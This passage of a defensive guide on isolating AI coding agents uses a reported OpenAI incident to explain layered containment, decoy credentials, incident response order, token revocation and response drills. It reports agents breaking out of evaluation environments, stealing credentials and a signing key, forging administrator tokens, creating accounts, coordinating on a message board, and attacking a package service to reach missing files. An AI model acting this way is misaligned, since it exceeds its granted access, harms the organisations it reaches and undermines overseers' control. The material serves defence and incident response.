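or once in 1,000 attacks. Now suppose they share a component that fails in one attack out of 20 and takes all three with it. The probability of total failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

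which is about 51 times as high.

A fourth layer of the same quality that also depends on the shared component barely helps, since the total falls only to about 0.0501. Halving the component's failure rate lowers it to about 0.026. Making just one of the three original layers independent of the component works much better, because that layer still has to fail separately:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595,

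or about once in 168 attacks.

These figures also apply only to a single attack. At one success per 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Agents that share their discoveries can do more damage, because once one succeeds, the rest can use the same route.

In the example, the firewall, tool gateway and model proxy run in separate containers on one runner and share its kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat all three. GitHub's branch rules, AWS's permissions and the separate logging account do not depend on that kernel, although an administrator whose login works everywhere could undo them all. The engineer can look for hidden dependencies by switching off one layer in a test copy and running the script again. With the firewall off, for example, GitHub should still refuse to show the private repositories.

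### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI first blocked outbound access from the affected research environment, then removed the package service from it. A small organisation can take measures closely similar to those in OpenAI's longer-term plan.

| Area | OpenAI's change | Equivalent in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a controlled cache for specific work. Workloads cannot change their own network rules | Install libraries before the agent starts, and remove its route to the package mirror |
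| Confinement | Untrusted code runs in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster | Run the agent in a container on a fresh virtual machine, with firewall rules at both levels |
| Testing | OpenAI's own models regularly look for gaps | Run the script every night and a test with a model occasionally |
| Monitoring | More sensors on machines, decoys, monitoring of agents' reasoning, and tools that stop all evaluations of one type | Use alerts and decoys, and have one switch that disables every agent workflow |

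For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most useful of the changes, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, staff had found the source of the scanning but did not stop it.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that written reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue.

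### Whether the test says much about ordinary agents

OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure the most its models could do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early analysis, therefore describes the result as a ceiling rather than normal behaviour. OpenAI's later experiments support this, as models compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The tasks were also unusual. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that had more room to reason were more likely to join in.

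A hundredfold reduction may still be too little for an agent that runs all day. If an unprotected agent attacked its surroundings in one run out of ten, a protected one would do so in one run out of 1,000. At 50 issues a day, with one run per issue, that would be about 18 attacks a year. The rate in triage should be far lower, because most bug reports are not impossible hacking tasks, but OpenAI did not measure it in its experiments.

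Some of the behaviour also appeared in ordinary work. In May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, and it tried to break into the package service to get them. Another agent left a note asking other agents for a protein data file it lacked. These runs did not use OpenAI's full production safeguards either, but coding agents often encounter missing files. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

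The test is strong evidence of what a capable agent can do once it tries to attack its surroundings, and isolation has to be designed for that capability. It is only weak evidence of how often a deployed agent will try. In the running example, a stranger's issue could contain a prompt injection that tells the agent to attack and tries to override safety instructions like those that made OpenAI's models better behaved.

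### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that looks useful but gives no access. No legitimate program or person uses it, so any use suggests that somebody is testing credentials they have found. On AWS, the engineer can create a key for an identity with no permissions and set an alarm for any request that uses it. The alarm should identify where the engineer left the key, so each location needs a different key.

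Decoy credentials work well with agents because agents often try the credentials they find. In July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and checked that they allowed writing before sharing them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also searched for a token, although it was not under attack.

A decoy is less certain to work if it is one credential among many. If an agent finds 20 keys, two of which are decoys, and tries five at random, it has about a 45% chance of using at least one decoy. If it tries ten, the chance rises to about 76%.

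The triage agent's firewall blocks AWS, so the alarm would sound only after the decoy key had left the container and someone outside had tried it. The program that checks outgoing comments and patches should also look for the decoy's exact text, though this won't catch an encoded copy. The engineer also has to keep decoys out of public files, where strangers' scanning programs would set them off constantly. Whoever runs the organisation's own secret scanner needs to be told which keys are decoys.

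A decoy cannot detect an agent that misuses only its legitimate access. If nothing sets off the alarm, the agent may still be compromised.

### Responding in order

Suppose that a decoy alarm comes from the job that fixes the login page, which can read the private library. The organisation should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the run.** The on-call engineer cancels the job, disables its workflow so that a new request cannot restart it, and stops any other workflow or agent that the job started.
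2. **Revoke its credentials.** The engineer revokes every credential the job could reach, along with every token, key or account that somebody could have created with them.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** GitHub destroys the runner when the job ends, so the logs need to be in the separate account already. On its own machines, the organisation should cut the network connection and copy the disk before it rebuilds anything.
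4. **Determine what was reachable.** The permission inventory gives the outer limit, and the logs may narrow it. Where the logs have gaps, the organisation has to assume that the agent used its access.
5. **Undo the changes.** Engineers reject the job's patches, remove anything it created and restore damaged data from the protected backups. They rebuild affected machines instead of trying to clean them, then run the boundary tests before they restart the agent.
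6. **Notify those affected.** The notice should explain what the agent could read or change, what is still uncertain and which credentials the recipient should replace.

The later steps can overlap. If a stolen credential belongs to another company, that company should hear about it immediately because it may be the only one that can revoke it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found. Hugging Face recognised two of them, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. In the European Union, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. According to Booth, state laws on AI incidents in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

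Searching logs can also miss credentials that an attacker took. noze reports that a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. Replacing every credential the attacker could have reached is safer than replacing only those found in a search. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about and then began a wider replacement as a precaution.

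Investigators may need an AI model to read thousands of actions quickly. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the real attack commands in its logs. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in those logs from leaving the company. SANS Internet Storm Center advises testing such a model on real malicious material before an incident.

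### Why disabling an account may not be enough

Disabling an account stops it from getting new tokens, but a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting tokens already issued. A one-hour token issued a minute before the account was disabled may work for another 59 minutes.

| What the engineer does | What may still work | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the agent's account | Tokens already issued | Revoke each token, or block it at the service until it expires |
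| Deletes the GitHub app's private key | App tokens from the past hour | Suspend the app's installation |
| Removes the right to assume an AWS role | Sessions that have already begun | Add a rule that refuses older sessions |
| Replaces a stolen password | Keys and accounts that the thief created | Find them in the logs and delete them |
| Revokes a forged token | New tokens made with the same stolen signing key | Replace the signing key |

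The last row describes a weakness that remained at OpenAI. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a copy of the key among files left over from the earlier activity and used it to make a new administrator token, which the service accepted. Shorter token lifetimes would not have helped, because anyone with the signing key could make another token. OpenAI's responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

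### Measuring a drill

A drill shows how long all this takes. The example organisation could hold one every six months. Each drill could start with a script that uses a decoy when few people are at work, because the agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face over a weekend.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| From the first use of the decoy until a person responds | 15 minutes |
| From that response until the run and everything it started have stopped | 10 minutes |
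| From the alarm until services refuse every test token | 60 minutes |
| From the alarm until there is a full list of what the job could reach | 4 hours |
| Time to restore the production database into an empty account | 8 hours, losing at most 24 hours of data |
| From the alarm until a notice to those affected is ready | 24 hours |

These targets are reasonable starting points for a small organisation, not an industry standard. To measure the third, an engineer issues one token of each kind before the drill, and a program makes a harmless request with each token every minute. The measurement ends when the last token stops working, not when somebody presses "revoke".

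OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows why the first two targets are so short. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store, and by 16:35 they were creating privileged programs on the cluster. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. If they had stopped the evaluations within 25 minutes of the alert, they would probably have prevented both actions.

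If staff keep missing the second target, a program can stop the run for them. OpenAI is working on this for evaluations whose alerts nobody answers. In the example, a false alarm would interrupt one job, which an engineer could run again.
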